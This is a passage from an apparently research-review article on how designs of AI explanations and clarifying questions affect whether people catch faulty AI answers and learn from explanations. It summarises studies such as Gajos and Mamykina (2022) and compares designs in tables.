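All of these differences were significant except the one in mental demand. People also spent about 20 seconds less deciding whether to accept the answer. The total saving is smaller than these times suggest because they exclude the time people spent answering the questions.

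People were more likely to miss a fault when it was in a part of the answer that the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of these answers, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. In one task, people needed a smart lock working within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, followed their preference, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with that part, or they may have liked it because it matched their choice, but the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

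Afterwards, the researchers pointed out each fault and asked people whether they had noticed it. People who had noticed the fault had left the faulty paragraph unchanged only 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected a problem, which was almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

Two in three answers were faulty, so this test was much harsher than ordinary use. If an assistant were right nine times out of ten, the same changes in acceptance would lead users to accept about ten more right answers for each additional wrong one. That could still do more harm than good, because accepting a wrong answer might leave a user without a lock when they need it, whereas questioning a right answer takes only a moment.

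### Can an explanation repay its cost by teaching?

An explanation that slows people down now could still be worthwhile if it makes them better at the task later. Suppose reading explanations adds eight seconds to each of 100 cases, or 800 seconds in total. If the person then makes two fewer errors in every 100 later cases, and each error would have lost them ten minutes, they save 12 seconds per case on average and recover the 800 seconds after about 67 cases.

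Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn in this way. Participants saw pairs of meals and decided which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Every fact came up three times, first to test what people already knew, then with help from a simulated AI, and finally without help to test what they had learned. The comparison groups worked without AI and found out after each answer whether it was right, and one of these groups also got a short explanation.

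| What people saw | Participants | Better decisions with the AI | Learned for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | Yes | No |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

People learned only when they had to use the explanation to reach an answer. Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn also when they answered before seeing the recommendation, but once people saw it, they apparently didn't need to think about the reasons. They cite a similar result from navigation. People who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but they learned more about the area without the arrows.

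The successful replication makes this one of the more reliable findings on explanations, but it has limits. The AI's advice was always right, so the experiments don't show what happens when people learn from a wrong explanation. That gap matters because property professionals in Bauer and colleagues' study applied lessons from two cities to a very different market. The researchers also tested learning within the same session, and they studied each design in a separate experiment, so they did not directly compare explanations with and without a recommendation.

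Explanations might also teach better if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. Ordinary explanations give reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations show why that choice is better than a particular alternative, which can be the one people would probably have chosen. For instance, if many people assume that a salad is low in fat, the system could explain why an avocado salad contains more fat than a plate of pasta. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues reported in 2025 that contrastive explanations that address likely misconceptions can improve people's decision-making skills.

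People also have to remember what they learn. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) proposes teaching a simple rule for ordinary cases first, then corrections for unusual ones. In the paper's example, a model adds $17,000 to the price of a typical house for each bathroom. For large houses, the user learns one correction of $51,000 more per bathroom, so each bathroom adds $68,000. The method sets as many corrections as possible to zero, so users have fewer numbers to remember than if they learned a separate formula for each group of houses.

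Bo and colleagues designed this to help people understand and predict the model. Remembering the rule could save a user from reading the same explanation for every house, but to spot a wrong estimate, the user also has to know when the rule fails.

### Comparing the designs

The table lists the main results. Blank cells mean that there is no comparison to report.

| Design | Compared with | Accuracy | Time | User preference |
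|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing designs | Explanation shown immediately | Same overall, better when the AI was wrong | | Seen as more complex |
| Partial explanation | Full explanation | More wrong suggestions accepted | | |
| Own answer first, no hurry | Advice shown immediately | Same | Same | |
| Own answer first, under time pressure | Advice shown immediately | Same overall, less poor advice accepted | 14 seconds longer | |
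| Confidence score | Prediction without a score | Same | | |
| Written explanation with evidence | Evidence without an explanation | Same | | Rated more helpful |
| Help with testing hypotheses | Recommendation | Same | | |
| Clarifying questions | Answer without questions | More right and more faulty answers accepted | 26 seconds less reading, not counting the questions | More satisfying |
| Explanation only | No AI | Better, with learning | | |

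"Same" means the researchers found no significant difference, though some experiments were too small to detect a modest one. The designs also had different comparison groups, so readers can't use the table to rank them. Explanations without a recommendation, for example, improved on having no AI at all, which is much easier than improving on an ordinary recommendation.

Several researchers suggest using the slower designs only where they are likely to help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos would use strict forcing in only a small share of cases, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* recommends it when the AI is not highly confident. This would save time, but the system has to pick the right cases, and Bansal and colleagues found with their adaptive explanations that low confidence is an imperfect guide.

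These designs might also lose their effect with use. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested them in single sessions. Someone may spend their first 30-second wait thinking about the case, but after a month they may use the wait to check their phone.
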